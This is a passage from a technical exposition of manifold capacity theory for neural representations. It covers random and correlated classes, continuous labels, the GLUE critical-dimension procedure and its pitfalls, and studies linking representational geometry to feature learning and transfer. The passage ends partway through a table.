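For small classes, Chung and colleagues write the anchor radius and dimension as R_g and D_g, where the subscript stands for Gaussian. These depend only on the shape of M, not on κ or t₀. The effective margin R_g√D_g is never smaller than ω(M) and is close to it when D_g is large. For the 25-dimensional ball it is 0.5, compared with a width of 0.495. For the cross-polytope, D_g is about 2 log D, which is roughly 9 for D = 100.

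### Larger classes

The extra margin grows with the size of a class, but the capacity cannot fall below 2/(2D + 1). The factor 1 + ‖s‖² explains why. As the class grows, its anchor points become longer, and a given change in w moves a long anchor further than a short one. When R_M√D_M is large, the shortfall is mostly due to the class's own extent, and its square is about R_M²D_M. Dividing by 1 + R_M² gives

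α ≈ (1 + R_M⁻²) / D_M.

For very large classes this approaches 1/D, because w has to be almost perpendicular to all D directions of every class.

For a ball with D = 20 and R = 1, the formula gives (1 + 1)/20 = 0.1, while the exact capacity is 2/21, or 0.095. Adding the width to the margin without the correction would give 0.049, about half the true value. In 1,000 dimensions the capacity is about 95 balls, and the escape theorem guarantees that up to 81 such balls with random labels are separable with at least 95 per cent probability.

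Chung and colleagues cover both small and large classes with one approximation,

α(κ) ≈ α₀( (κ + R_M√D_M) / √(1 + R_M²) ),

and conclude that a high-dimensional class of any shape has about the same capacity as a ball with radius R_M and dimension D_M. They report that D_M of about 5 is enough in practice. For the ball with D = 20 and R = 1, the approximation gives 0.091. A large imposed margin makes the shape irrelevant, because the capacity then tends to 1/κ² for every class.

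Doubling the size of a class doubles R_g and leaves D_g unchanged, but R_M and D_M depend on the size of the class relative to its distance from the origin, so they change in more complicated ways. A class with a few long directions and many short ones has a low anchor dimension D_M when it is small. As it grows, w becomes perpendicular to the long directions, the short ones start to matter, and D_M rises towards D.

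### Checks against simulation

The natural test is to build random classes, label them at random and search for a separating w. The search is harder than it is for points because a continuous class imposes infinitely many constraints. Chung and colleagues used a cutting-plane method, which solves the problem for a few points, adds the point whose constraint the solution violates most, and repeats.

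They tested ellipsoids with 10 axes of length r and 190 of length 0.1r. For small r, the theory gives D_g ≈ 14 and R_g ≈ 0.9r, so the ellipsoids behave like 14-dimensional balls even though they extend in 200 dimensions. The extra margin reaches 1 near r = 0.3, and as r grows further, D_M rises towards 200 and the capacity falls towards 1/200. The simulated capacities, averaged over five repetitions with 50 random labellings each, closely matched both the full formula and the ball approximation over the whole range of r. The theory also agreed with simulations of cross-polytopes with D = 100 in 200 dimensions, and of ring-shaped curves, which model a neural population's responses as an object rotates through a full circle.

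Chung and colleagues also tested the theory on ellipsoids with realistic axis lengths. They took the last-layer responses of GoogLeNet, an image-recognition network, to one class of ImageNet images and measured their spread in each direction. The layer has 1,024 neurons and the responses spread in 1,023 dimensions, but so unevenly that D_g is only about 15. The researchers then built ellipsoids whose axis lengths were these spreads multiplied by a scale r. The capacity fell rapidly once r exceeded about 0.03, and 1/α came close to D for r above 10. Simulation and theory again agreed.

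This supports using the theory when D is close to N, where its derivation does not apply directly. It is weaker evidence about GoogLeNet itself, because the test used smooth, randomly oriented ellipsoids with the axis lengths of one real class, whereas a network's actual classes differ in shape and tend to be correlated.

### Different shapes and rare labels

If the classes have different shapes and class μ generates the cone K_μ, the product rule replaces P·δ(K) with the sum of the δ(K_μ), so the overall inverse capacity is the average of the inverse capacities for each class. If half of the classes are points and half are balls with D = 20 and R = 1, then 1/α is (0.5 + 10.5)/2 = 5.5 and the capacity is 0.18. Chung and colleagues derive the same averaging rule from the replica calculation.

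Unequal numbers of positive and negative labels require a threshold b. A positive class must then reach the margin κ + b, while a negative class needs only κ − b. If a fraction ρ of the classes is positive, the inverse capacity is

min over b of { ρ/α(κ + b) + (1 − ρ)/α(κ − b) }.

For balls with D = 20 and R = 1 at ρ = 0.1 and zero margin, evaluating the formula numerically gives a capacity of about 0.24 instead of 0.095. Rare labels stop raising the capacity when the classes are too large, because the threshold b must exceed the spread of the negative classes. The best b therefore grows with R, and the positive classes' contribution to the inverse capacity, about ρb², grows with ρR². Chung and colleagues find a substantial gain only when ρR_g² is well below 1. When ρR_g² is far above 1, the capacity is close to 1/D even for very rare labels.

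### Correlated classes

So far we have treated the axes and centres of different classes as independent. In a real network, the responses to cats and dogs probably lie closer together than the responses to cats and lorries, and a change in lighting may move all three in a similar direction. *Linear Classification of Neural Manifolds with Correlated Variability* (Wakhloo, Sussman and Chung, 2022) extends the replica formula to include these correlations.

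Let C be the matrix of average inner products between all P(D + 1) centres and axes. For given labels, let C_y be the same matrix with each entry multiplied by the labels of the two classes involved. If V and T now stand for the stacked vectors of all classes, the capacity is

1/α(κ) = (1/P) · E[ min (V − T)ᵀ C_y⁻¹ (V − T) ].

The minimum is over all V that achieve the margin on every class, T is Gaussian with covariance C_y, and the average is over both T and the labels. The quantity in brackets is a squared Mahalanobis distance, which measures each direction in units of its own standard deviation, so moving T by a given amount adds less to the distance in directions where T varies more. Without correlations, C is the identity matrix and the formula splits into P separate problems, one for each class.

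The cone argument also explains this formula. A linear change of coordinates turns the Mahalanobis distance back into ordinary distance, makes the random subspace uniformly oriented again, and turns the product of dual cones into another convex cone, which the subspace must enter. At zero margin the kinematic formula then applies to each labelling, and N must exceed the statistical dimension of the new cone's polar. The product rule no longer works because the new cone couples all the classes, so each sample of T requires solving one problem with P(D + 1) unknowns instead of P problems with D + 1 unknowns each.

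Wakhloo and colleagues work out the case of balls in which any two centres have correlation ψ, and corresponding axes of any two classes have correlation λ. For balls of radius R at distance 1 from the origin, the capacity at zero margin depends on the radius and both correlations only through

R_eff = R · √(1 − λ) / √(1 − ψ).

Equally correlated vectors consist of a shared component and independent remainders. The shared part of the centres acts like a threshold, which doesn't help when the labels are balanced. The shared parts of the axes extend every class in the same few directions. Making w perpendicular to all the shared components uses up only D + 1 dimensions, however many classes there are. The classes then reduce to balls with independent centres scaled by √(1 − ψ) and independent axes scaled by √(1 − λ).

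Capacity therefore rises when the axes are correlated and falls when the centres are. For D = 20 and R = 1, an axis correlation of 0.75 gives R_eff = 0.5 and raises the capacity from 0.095 to about 0.21. A centre correlation of 0.75 gives R_eff = 2 and lowers the capacity to about 0.06. If both correlations are 0.75, the effects cancel.

Wakhloo and colleagues say that the capacity falls to zero as the centre correlation approaches 1, which is true only for a positive margin. At zero margin, the limit is 2/(2D + 1), the capacity of whole flat subspaces, because even tiny differences between the centres are enough to separate the classes. Their closed formula for balls is also slightly approximate, because it treats the length of the axis part of V as the same for every class. For uncorrelated balls with D = 20 and R = 1, it gives 0.091, while the exact value is 0.095.

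For other shapes, Wakhloo and colleagues compute the general formula numerically. On clouds of Gaussian points, it still matched simulations as the correlations grew, while the formula for independent classes and an earlier correction, which removes the main directions shared by the class centres, became less accurate. They then compared the methods on features from ResNet50, an image network trained with SimCLR, which uses no labels and teaches a network to recognise altered versions of the same image. In the later layers, the earlier correction considerably overestimated the capacity, while the general formula followed the simulated values. The comparison used few data points because simulating the capacity of large classes takes too much computation.

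### Continuous labels

The most recent extension replaces the binary label with a number, such as the size or position of an object. Slatton, Chou and Chung (2026), in *Linear Readout of Neural Manifolds with Continuous Variables*, require w·x to lie within a tolerance ε of the class's label for every point x of the class. The capacity is again the largest load at which such a w exists, and its inverse is an average squared distance from a Gaussian vector to a convex cone, divided by P. This cone consists of all positive multiples of the allowed output vectors, and it is not a product because all the outputs must be scaled by the same factor.

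For random points with independent Gaussian labels of standard deviation σ, the capacity depends only on the ratio of the tolerance ε to σ. At zero tolerance it is 1, because N linear equations in N unknowns generally have a solution and N + 1 do not. At ε = σ, evaluating the paper's formula numerically gives about 1.85. Correlated labels have a smaller spread around their common value, so a label correlation of ρ is equivalent to multiplying the tolerance by 1/√(1 − ρ). For balls, correlations between centres and between axes change only the effective radius, by the same factors as in classification.

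Slatton and colleagues also applied a version of the theory for finite data sets to recordings from the visual cortex of macaques viewing objects of varying size and position against changing backgrounds. The researchers divided the range of each variable into five intervals and treated the responses within an interval as one class. The capacity for size, horizontal position and vertical position increased from the raw pixels to area V4, and again from V4 to the inferior temporal cortex, a later stage of visual processing.

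## Measuring critical dimension on a trained network

An image classifier with ten classes and 512 neurons in its last hidden layer has a load of 10/512, or about 0.02. The theory of random classes does not apply directly to such a network. It defines capacity as the load at which classes stop being separable as their number grows, but this network's number of classes is fixed at ten. The theory also needs a statistical model of how the classes lie relative to one another. Chung and colleagues assumed independent classes, and Wakhloo and colleagues allowed Gaussian correlations, but training may arrange the classes in ways that fit neither model. Chou, Uzdelewicz and colleagues note in *Two Speeds of Learning* (2026) that such assumptions often fail on real data.

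A method called GLUE (Geometry Linked to Untangling Efficiency) avoids both problems. Chou, Kim and colleagues (2024) introduced it for recordings of brain activity in *Geometry Linked to Untangling Efficiency Reveals Structure and Computation in Neural Populations*, and applied it to more than seven datasets. GLUE keeps the data fixed and removes dimensions with a random projection, instead of adding classes until no classifier exists.

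### Random projections of fixed data

The measurement uses the activations of a layer with N neurons, grouped into P classes, each labeled +1 or −1. A random matrix Π projects all the activations onto n dimensions, and p(n) is the probability that a hyperplane through the origin still separates the positive classes from the negative ones. If the original data are separable, p(n) rises from 0 at n = 0 to 1 at n = N. The critical dimension N_crit is the smallest n at which p(n) is at least one half, and the capacity is P/N_crit. Researchers call classes with a low N_crit untangled, because they stay separable in a low-dimensional random subspace.

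For P single points with random labels, this definition agrees with the earlier one. Cover's count gives a probability of linear separability of one half at P = 2n, so N_crit = P/2 and the capacity is 2.

### Why critical dimension is a statistical dimension

A weight vector w in the projected space gives a point x the value w·(Πx) = (Πᵀw)·x, so it acts on the original data as the weight vector Πᵀw. As w varies, Πᵀw ranges over a random n-dimensional subspace of the original space. The projected classes are separable exactly when this subspace contains a weight vector that separates the original classes.

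Let K be the cone generated by the signed points, which are the activation vectors multiplied by the labels of their classes. The separating weight vectors fill the interior of the dual cone of K, which has statistical dimension N − δ(K). By the kinematic formula, a random n-dimensional subspace typically enters the dual cone when n + N − δ(K) > N. Therefore

N_crit ≈ δ(K).

Slatton and colleagues prove the corresponding result for continuous labels with a tolerance ε. The set A of allowed weight vectors is convex, but it is not a cone, because doubling a weight vector doubles its outputs. A subspace contains every multiple of each of its vectors, so it meets A exactly when it shares a ray with A⁺, the cone of all nonnegative multiples of vectors in A. The argument holds only if A does not contain the zero vector. If it did, a readout that ignored the data would be accurate enough, and the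 capacity would be infinite.

The kinematic formula then puts the transition at N − δ(A⁺), the average squared distance from a standard Gaussian vector to A⁺. The error term is the same as before. If n is at least √(8 log(4/η) N) below the transition, a suitable readout exists after projection with probability at most η. If n is at least that far above it, the probability is at least 1 − η.

Setting η = 1/3 shows that the true critical dimension differs from the formula's value by at most √(8 log 12 · N), or about 4.5√N. This guarantee is weak for small layers because it allows an error of up to 22 dimensions at N = 25 and 63 at N = 200.

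The formula is much more accurate in practice. Slatton and colleagues tested it on the pixels of the images from the macaque experiment, using vertical position as the label. With five classes of five images in 25 dimensions, p(n) rose gradually, without a sharp threshold, but the formula still approximated the simulated capacity well. With five classes of 40 images in 200 dimensions, p(n) rose more steeply and the formula almost matched the simulated capacity.

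For classification with a fixed labelling, intrinsic volumes give a better guarantee. Let V be a random dimension drawn according to the intrinsic volumes of K. The interlacing bounds of Amelunxen and colleagues place N_crit within one dimension of the median of V. V has mean δ(K) and variance at most 2δ(K), and a median is at most one standard deviation from the mean, so N_crit lies within √(2δ(K)) + 1 of δ(K). If δ(K) = 10, the error is at most 5.5, regardless of the layer's size. For a layer of 512 neurons, the general error term would give a bound of about 101.

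P/δ(K) is also the capacity of an infinite model built from the data. *Feature Learning beyond the Lazy-Rich Dichotomy* (Chou, Le and colleagues, 2025) describes this model, which contains many copies of all P classes, each copy embedded in a much larger space by its own random Gaussian matrix. The classes within a copy keep their shapes and correlations, while different copies are independent. Each copy therefore uses up δ(K) dimensions, as a single random class did in the earlier theory. Since a copy contains P classes, the load at capacity is P/δ(K), with δ(K) averaged over the labellings.

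### Two definitions, half a dimension apart

Slatton and colleagues define N_crit by the median, as above. Chou, Uzdelewicz and colleagues define it by a sum instead:

N_crit = (1 − p(1)) + (1 − p(2)) + … + (1 − p(N)).

For a fixed labelling, the Crofton formula shows exactly how this sum is related to the statistical dimension. Applied to the dual cone of K, it gives

1 − p(n) = 2 · (v_{n+1} + v_{n+3} + v_{n+5} + …),

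where the v's are the intrinsic volumes of K. When we add these terms from n = 1 upwards, v_k appears with a total weight of k if k is even and k − 1 if k is odd. The odd-numbered intrinsic volumes of a cone that is not a subspace add up to one half, so the sum is exactly δ(K) − 1/2. Starting the sum at n = 0 would add 1 and give δ(K) + 1/2. Half a dimension hardly matters when N_crit is 20, but it is a large error for nearly collapsed classes, whose N_crit is close to 1.

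The two definitions can differ much more after averaging over labellings. Suppose a network has three pairs of classes, with statistical dimensions of 4, 4 and 40. The sum averages to about 16, but the median is near 5 because the two easy pairs alone can raise the overall probability to one half. A large gap between the two values suggests that a few pairs are much harder to separate than the rest.

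Two papers contain misprinted formulas that would give wrong results if coded as written. Chou, Uzdelewicz and colleagues define the median as the largest n with p(n) ≥ 1/2, which is always N. Chou, Le and colleagues sum p(n) instead of 1 − p(n). That sum is about N − δ(K), which would make the most tangled classes seem to have the highest capacity.

### The procedure

One way to find N_crit is to project the data many times at different values of n and search for the point where half of the projections are separable. Chou, Uzdelewicz and colleagues recommend the statistical dimension as the faster and more accurate route:

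1. Choose a layer. Studies of classifiers usually take the last layer before the output, because the network itself reads that layer linearly.
2. Choose the classes and the dichotomies, such as all pairs of classes, each class against the rest, or all labellings.
3. Draw the same number of points from each class.
4. Check that the points are separable under every dichotomy, for instance with a linear program.
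5. Draw a standard Gaussian vector g with N entries. Find the v that minimises ‖v − g‖² subject to y v·x ≥ 0 for every point x with label y.
6. Record ‖g − v‖², repeat with fresh vectors, and average over vectors, dichotomies and samples of points.

Step 5 is a quadratic program that projects g onto the dual cone of K. The remainder g − v is the projection of g onto the mirror image of K, so its average squared length is δ(K). The program has N unknowns, but its dual has one nonnegative multiplier per point, so a pair of classes with 30 points each gives 60 unknowns whatever the width of the layer.

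Chou, Uzdelewicz and colleagues used 200 Gaussian vectors, 30 points per class and pairwise dichotomies, and averaged the results over 50 repeats. The whole geometric analysis took about a minute of processor time for each saved network state. In *Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers*, Chou, Kirsanov and colleagues (2026) also compared pairs of classes but drew 50 points from each. For large pretrained networks, they repeated the random choice of two classes and their points 100 times.

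With 200 vectors the numerical error is small. If N_crit is 10, the earlier variance bounds give a standard error between 0.32 and 0.45 for one repeat, and about a tenth of a dimension or less for the average over 50 repeats. The choice of points and class pairs also adds variation, and using more Gaussian vectors cannot reduce it.

Shuffling the labels of the individual points gives a reference value for N_crit. If the points are linearly independent, Cover's count implies that δ(K), averaged over all labellings of the points, is exactly half the number of points. For a pair of classes with 30 points each, a representation that carries no information about the class should therefore have an N_crit of about 30. If each class has instead collapsed to a single point, N_crit is between 0.5 and 1.5.

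### A test with two points

The simplest test of the code uses two classes of one point each, at an angle φ to each other. With opposite labels, the signed points are at an angle of π − φ. They generate a planar wedge, so

N_crit = 1/2 + (π − φ)/π = 3/2 − φ/π.

With equal labels, the wedge has angle φ, and N_crit is 1/2 + φ/π. The average of N_crit over all four labellings is 1 at every angle. At φ = 30°, opposite labels give 1.33 and equal labels give 0.67.

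This test can catch two errors that may result from following the published formulas. Some versions write N_crit as the average of the largest value of (g·u)² over the unit vectors u in K. This is correct only if negative inner products are set to zero before squaring, a condition that Chou, Le and colleagues include but both 2026 papers omit. Chou, Kirsanov and colleagues also print one formula that projects g onto the span of the points instead of the cone, although their appendix uses the cone. For perpendicular points with opposite labels, the correct value is 1. Squaring without removing negative values gives about 1.82, and projecting onto the span gives 2.

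A larger test uses any P linearly independent points. Averaged over all 2^P labellings, N_crit must equal P/2, whatever the positions of the points.

### Errors that produce no warning

The quadratic program has a solution even when the data are inseparable, because v = 0 satisfies every constraint. If the points are in general position but not separable, v = 0 is the only solution once the program is restricted to the span of the data, and the recorded squared lengths average to the dimension of that span. For an inseparable pair of classes with more than 512 points in a layer of 512 neurons, the estimate would be 512. One such pair among the 45 in a ten-class network would raise the average by about 11. The signs of an inseparable pair are an estimate close to the rank of the data and solutions that are zero for every g.

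Drawing fewer points usually solves the problem, since up to N points in general position are separable under every labelling. Chou, Kirsanov and colleagues use a preprocessing step, Gaussianization, to ensure separability, and Chou, Uzdelewicz and colleagues mention applying a simple kernel in some cases. An invertible linear map cannot make inseparable data separable. If either step makes inseparable points separable, N_crit describes the transformed points, and a linear readout of the original layer may not exist.

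Adding a point to a class never shrinks K, so it cannot lower N_crit. Classes with more sampled points therefore look more tangled. With uninformative labels, going from 30 to 50 points per class raises the expected N_crit from about 30 to about 50, so values from studies with different sample sizes are not comparable. Rerunning the analysis with half the points shows how strongly the result depends on sample size.

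Paraouty, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Sensory cortex plasticity supports auditory social learning*, faced this problem with recordings of responses to two sounds, one of which signalled the animal to respond. They drew half of the trials for one sound and an equal number for the other, and averaged the capacity over 30 such draws. They used the older infinite-model method, but the same sampling works equally well for GLUE.

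**The choice of dichotomies.** Chou, Le and colleagues average over all labellings of the classes, whereas both 2026 papers on classification use pairwise dichotomies. The two choices can give different results on the same data, as the test with two points shows. If each class is a single point, the average over all labellings is P/2 however close together the points are, so it cannot detect correlations between class centres. With pairwise dichotomies, N_crit rises as the angle between two points shrinks, so these correlations are detectable.

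The P in the capacity formula must also match the number of classes in the dichotomy used to measure N_crit. For a pair of classes, P is 2. Dividing 10 by a pairwise N_crit because the network has ten classes would make the capacity five times too large.

The formulas above use hyperplanes through the origin, so moving the origin changes N_crit. Suppose two classes lie in the same direction from the origin, one at distance 1 and the other at distance 3. No hyperplane through the origin separates them, but a threshold at distance 2 does. This matters for layers that end in a ReLU, where no activation is negative and all the classes may share a large mean. If subtracting the overall mean changes the results a lot, the choice of origin matters.

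Replacing the constraints in step 5 with y(v·x − b) ≥ 0, where b is free and unpenalized, allows a threshold after projection. For two classes, the relevant cone consists of the positive multiples of differences between a positively labeled point and a negatively labeled one, the cone that Bandeira and colleagues used for projected convex sets. K contains this cone, so a threshold can lower N_crit but cannot raise it. With a threshold, opposite labels in the two-point test should give 0.5 at every angle. Appending a constant coordinate before the projection is not equivalent, because the random projection mixes that coordinate with the others.

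### Effective dimension, radius and utility

N_crit measures only how tangled the classes are. GLUE uses anchor points to investigate why, and the quadratic program already supplies them. The program's solution has the form v = g + Σλyx, with one multiplier λ ≥ 0 for each point x. For each draw of g, a class's anchor point s is the average of its points weighted by their multipliers. The average of s over all draws is the anchor centre s₀, and the remainder s₁ = s − s₀ is the axis part, which varies from draw to draw.

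For uncorrelated spheres, the three measures of Chou, Kirsanov and colleagues have simple interpretations:

- The effective dimension D_eff is the average of (g·s₁)²/‖s₁‖². It measures in how many directions the anchor can follow g.
- The effective radius R_eff is the typical length of s₁ divided by the length of s₀.
- The effective utility Ψ_eff is the average of (g·s₁)²/(g·s)², the share of the squared projection that comes from variation within the class.

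Real classes are correlated, so the general definitions treat all of them together. Let S be the matrix whose P rows are the anchor points multiplied by their labels, and split it into S₀ for the centres and S₁ for the axis parts. Define

a = (Sg)ᵀ (SSᵀ)† (Sg),

b = (S₁g)ᵀ (S₁S₁ᵀ)† (S₁g),

c = (S₁g)ᵀ (S₀S₀ᵀ + S₁S₁ᵀ)† (S₁g),

where † denotes the pseudoinverse, which extends the matrix inverse to matrices that have none. Here a is the squared length of the projection of g onto the span of the anchor points, and b is the same quantity for their axis parts. The third quantity, c, is a reduced version of b that also takes the size of the centres into account. With E for the average over g and the labellings, the measures are

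D_eff = E[b]/P, R_eff = √(E[c]/E[b − c]), Ψ_eff = E[c]/E[a],

and they combine to give

N_crit = P · D_eff / (Ψ_eff · (1 + R_eff⁻²)).

The last formula is an identity because 1 + R_eff⁻² equals E[b]/E[c], so E[b] and E[c] cancel, leaving E[a]. Its agreement with data is therefore not evidence for the theory. The formula is useful for attributing a change in N_crit to D_eff, R_eff and Ψ_eff. The classes become easier to separate when D_eff or R_eff falls, or when Ψ_eff rises, with the other two held fixed.

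Without Ψ_eff, the formula is the earlier approximation for large classes, α ≈ (1 + R⁻²)/D. If the effective dimension and radius equal the actual ones, a utility of 0.95 accounts for the error of that approximation for balls of dimension 20 and radius 1. As the balls shrink towards points, D_eff stays near their dimension, but R_eff and Ψ_eff tend to 0. The product of Ψ_eff and 1 + R_eff⁻² stays finite, and N_crit tends to its value for single points.

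Small solver errors can also make a too large. If all of a class's multipliers are zero for a given g, the class has no effect on the solution and its row must be left out of S. Some solvers return tiny positive numbers instead of zeros, and dividing by their sum turns them into an ordinary anchor point. In the test with two single points, this would give an average a of 2 instead of 1. Computing N_crit from ‖g − v‖² and using the anchor points only for the geometry is safer.

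Chou, Le and colleagues tested an earlier version of the measures on artificial data, using two Gaussian clouds of 200 points in 1,000 dimensions. As they varied the true dimension from 2 to 10 and the true radius from 0.8 to 2, the measured values changed accordingly. But the measures are not independent, because strongly correlated centres also raised the effective radius and strongly correlated axes lowered the effective dimension. A change in R_eff may therefore reflect a change in how the classes lie relative to each other, even if no class has changed size.

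Two further measures describe these correlations directly. Centre alignment compares the directions of the anchor centres of different classes, and axis alignment compares the directions of their axis parts. Chou, Uzdelewicz and colleagues use the absolute cosine of the angle between the vectors. Chou, Kirsanov and colleagues use the absolute inner product, which also depends on the vectors' lengths, so the two papers' values are not comparable. The main text of *Two Speeds of Learning* says that axis alignment makes classes easier to separate, but an appendix says the opposite. The main text agrees with the simulations of Chou, Le and colleagues and with the formula of Wakhloo and colleagues.

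### What best-case accuracy misses

A trained linear classifier can search the whole space for the best direction, whereas N_crit depends on how many other directions would also work. Chou, Uzdelewicz and colleagues illustrate the difference with two Gaussian classes in the plane, centred at (μ, 0) and (−μ, 0). Both have standard deviation σ₁ horizontally and σ₂ vertically. The best boundary is the vertical axis, and its accuracy is Φ(μ/σ₁), where Φ is the normal cumulative distribution function, so the vertical spread makes no difference to it.

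Now project the data onto a line at an angle θ to the horizontal. The best possible accuracy on that line is

Φ( μ|cos θ| / √(σ₁² cos² θ + σ₂² sin² θ) ),

which does depend on σ₂. For μ = 1 and σ₁ = 0.5, the best accuracy over all directions is 97.7 per cent. At 45 degrees, the accuracy is 97.5 per cent if the classes are narrow needles with σ₂ = 0.1, 92 per cent if they are round, and 58 per cent if they are tall, with σ₂ = 5. Chou, Uzdelewicz and colleagues varied the vertical spread over two orders of magnitude. The accuracy of the best classifier stayed flat, the average accuracy over random directions fell steadily, and N_crit rose.

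A version with bounded classes allows an exact comparison. Each class is a ball of radius R that extends only parallel to the boundary, with its centre at distance 1 from it. In the plane, the classes are two vertical segments, and in 100 dimensions they are 99-dimensional balls. Negating the points in the negative class places both classes in the same circular cone of half-angle arctan R. The statistical dimension of this cone depends strongly on R, although the margin is always 1.

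| Radius R | Best margin | N_crit in the plane | N_crit in 100 dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.56 | 1.9 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 50 |
| 10 | 1 | 1.44 | 98.1 |

In this example, a high N_crit means that a readout must avoid many directions that carry no information about the class. A good readout can still exist, and another linear layer could remove the difficulty by shrinking those directions. For the same reason, rescaling the neurons, for instance to equal variance, can change N_crit without changing separability in the full space.

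N_crit also has a biological interpretation. *Representational learning by optimization of neural manifolds in an olfactory memory network* (Hu, Temiz et al., 2024) describes manifold capacity as reflecting the number of randomly chosen neurons that a downstream neuron needs to classify the data. This holds only if a random subset of neurons behaves like a random projection, which requires the information to be spread over many neurons. If only one of 100 neurons responds, with +1 for one class and −1 for the other, almost any projection onto a single line separates the classes. However, a random subset must contain 50 neurons to have an even chance of including the one that responds.

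## What the measurements show about trained networks

In image classifiers, the classes become easier to separate from one layer to the next. Cohen and colleagues showed this in 2020 with the theory of random classes. Capacity rose towards the last layers as the classes became smaller, lower-dimensional and less correlated. Chou, Uzdelewicz and colleagues have since criticised the approximations behind these results. Also in 2020, Mamou and colleagues found that categories such as parts of speech become separable in the deeper layers of language models.

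Using the random slices of input space described earlier, Fort and colleagues also found that the confident regions of more accurate networks tend to have a higher effective dimension. This is compatible with a low N_crit in the last layer, because a good classifier maps a large and varied set of images to a compact set of features.

Later studies use GLUE, mostly on the last hidden layer. SueYeon Chung, who helped develop the theory of random classes, co-wrote both 2020 studies and the three GLUE studies discussed next, so most of this evidence comes from one research group.

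### What capacity adds to weight and kernel measures

A network can fit its labels while its internal features hardly change. If its designers multiply its outputs by a large factor, tiny changes to the weights are enough to fit the labels, and the features stay close to their random starting values. Researchers call this lazy learning. In rich learning, the features change to suit the task. Test accuracy improves in both cases, so it is a poor way to tell which one occurred.

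Chou, Le and colleagues varied the output factor to produce networks between the two extremes, then tested which measurements ordered them correctly. They trained two image classifiers, VGG-11 and ResNet-18, on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, and trained two-layer networks on artificial Gaussian clouds. In both settings, richer training led to higher capacity.

For the two-layer networks, they compared capacity with four other measures:

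- test accuracy;
- the size of the change in the weights, relative to their initial size;
- how well the neural tangent kernel matches the labels, where the kernel describes how a small training step on one input changes the output for another;
- how well the inner products between features match the labels.

Chou, Uzdelewicz and colleagues repeated the experiment with five levels of richness. Capacity ranked all five correctly throughout training, while test accuracy was almost the same for each. Weight change and kernel alignment reflected some differences early but later misordered some levels. The match between features and labels sometimes ordered the levels completely wrong.

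Measures of change also leave out where a network started. Chou, Le and colleagues trained recurrent networks of 300 units on simulated neuroscience tasks, varying the rank of the initial connection matrix. Earlier work had found that networks with a low initial rank change their weights more, which suggested that they learn richer features. In this study, the capacity of the networks with a low initial rank rose more, but only because it started lower. All the networks ended with about the same capacity. Their final geometry still differed, and those with a low initial rank had a larger radius and a lower dimension.

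A theorem supports the use of capacity in one simple case, a two-layer network with a fixed random readout, in the limit where the numbers of training points, inputs and hidden neurons grow in proportion. After one step of gradient descent, capacity increases with the learning rate, which in this model determines how much of the hidden direction behind the labels the weights absorb. The proof covers only one step because the Gaussian approximation it relies on may fail after that. The theorem also doesn't explain why capacity outperforms test accuracy in the experiments, since it implies that accuracy is an increasing function of capacity and both would therefore rank the learning rates in the same order.

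Chou, Le and colleagues froze the networks trained on CIFAR-10 and fitted linear probes to their features for CIFAR-100, whose 100 classes were not in the training data. As training became richer, accuracy on CIFAR-10 kept improving, but probe accuracy on CIFAR-100 rose at first and then fell sharply in the richest regime. The capacity of the CIFAR-100 classes fell too, because their radius grew in VGG-11 and their dimension grew in ResNet-18. This agreement is unsurprising, since capacity and probe accuracy both measure how easily a linear classifier separates the new classes. A useful warning of the drop would have to come from measurements on the CIFAR-10 classes.

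### Predicting failure on new classes

Chou, Kirsanov and colleagues looked for such a warning. They trained networks on CIFAR-10 using five kinds of architecture (ResNet, VGG, MobileNet, EfficientNet and DenseNet) and two optimisers. For each combination of architecture and optimiser, they trained 48 networks, covering four learning rates, four strengths of weight decay and three random seeds. All the networks correctly classified more than 99 per cent of the training images and between 88 and 95 per cent of the test images. The researchers then froze the networks and tested linear probes on CIFAR-100 and, for some networks, on a subset of ImageNet.

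Networks with a higher effective dimension and utility on CIFAR-10 consistently did better on the new classes. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 and simple statistics such as the share of active neurons correlated weakly and inconsistently with probe accuracy. Scores based on the network's confidence and a measure of neural collapse (the tendency of each class to shrink towards a point late in training) were also less reliable. Numerical rank, the number of directions in which a class varies appreciably, predicted probe accuracy in most settings but failed in a few, such as VGG-19 trained with stochastic gradient descent.

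The participation ratio, a much simpler measure, was also a strong predictor for every architecture. For a single class, it is (Σλ)²/Σλ², where the λ are the class's variances along its principal axes. If a class varies equally in ten directions and not at all in the others, the ratio is 10. Computing it requires only the class's covariance matrix, with no random vectors, quadratic programs or data from other classes. The experiment is therefore good evidence that compressed classes are associated with poor transfer, but weaker evidence that predicting poor transfer requires GLUE.

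The design also put accuracy at a disadvantage, because all the networks had test accuracies between 88 and 95 per cent, which left little variation to correlate with anything else. The result shows that geometry can distinguish networks of similar accuracy, which are common in practice, but not that accuracy is uninformative in general.

A low effective dimension can be a bad sign for transfer even though it raises capacity when radius and utility stay the same. Suppose each class varies in a single feature, such as the length of an animal's fur, and forms a segment of half-length 1 at distance 1 from the origin. Random classes of this shape have a capacity of 1. If training removes the variation, each class shrinks to a point and the capacity doubles to 2. But long-haired and short-haired animals in the same class now have identical features, so no probe can tell them apart. Capacity doesn't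 reflect this loss because it depends only on the distinctions the network was trained to make, but a new task may depend on fur length.

Effective dimension and utility detect different forms of this compression. The dimension falls when classes stop varying in some directions, whereas the utility falls when they shrink without becoming much easier to separate. Capacity itself is not the warning sign, because a lower dimension raises it while a lower utility reduces it.

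A high effective dimension is a good sign for transfer only among networks that have learned the original task about equally well, because untrained networks have a very high effective dimension and transfer poorly. The relation also applies only to new classes. On CIFAR-10 images corrupted by noise, fog or compression, ordinary test accuracy was the best predictor, although it did not always work.

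These are correlations, and the training settings could explain them. For example, strong weight decay might both compress the classes and remove features that new classes need. Effective dimension would then predict failure without causing it. A direct test would be to change the effective dimension during training, for instance with a penalty, and check whether transfer also changes. Chou, Kirsanov and colleagues propose such interventions as future work.

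### Choosing between two sets of ImageNet weights

The researchers then used the finding to choose between sets of pretrained weights. For 20 architectures, the PyTorch library offers two sets trained on ImageNet, v1 and v2, and v2 is more accurate on ImageNet. The rule from the CIFAR experiments is to prefer the set with the higher effective dimension and utility. It makes a prediction only when both differences exceed the sum of the two standard errors. The researchers tested the rule with linear probes on nine datasets, from flowers and cars to skin lesions.

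The published table gives predictions for 14 architectures, although the count in the main text is 15. The rule selected v1 for 13 of them and v2 for one. Three of the pairs show the range of outcomes, with accuracies in per cent.

| Network | Weights | D_eff | ImageNet | Pets | Cars | Aircraft |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RegNet Y, 1.6GF | v1 | 11.06 | 77.95 | 92.30 | 53.89 | 42.75 |
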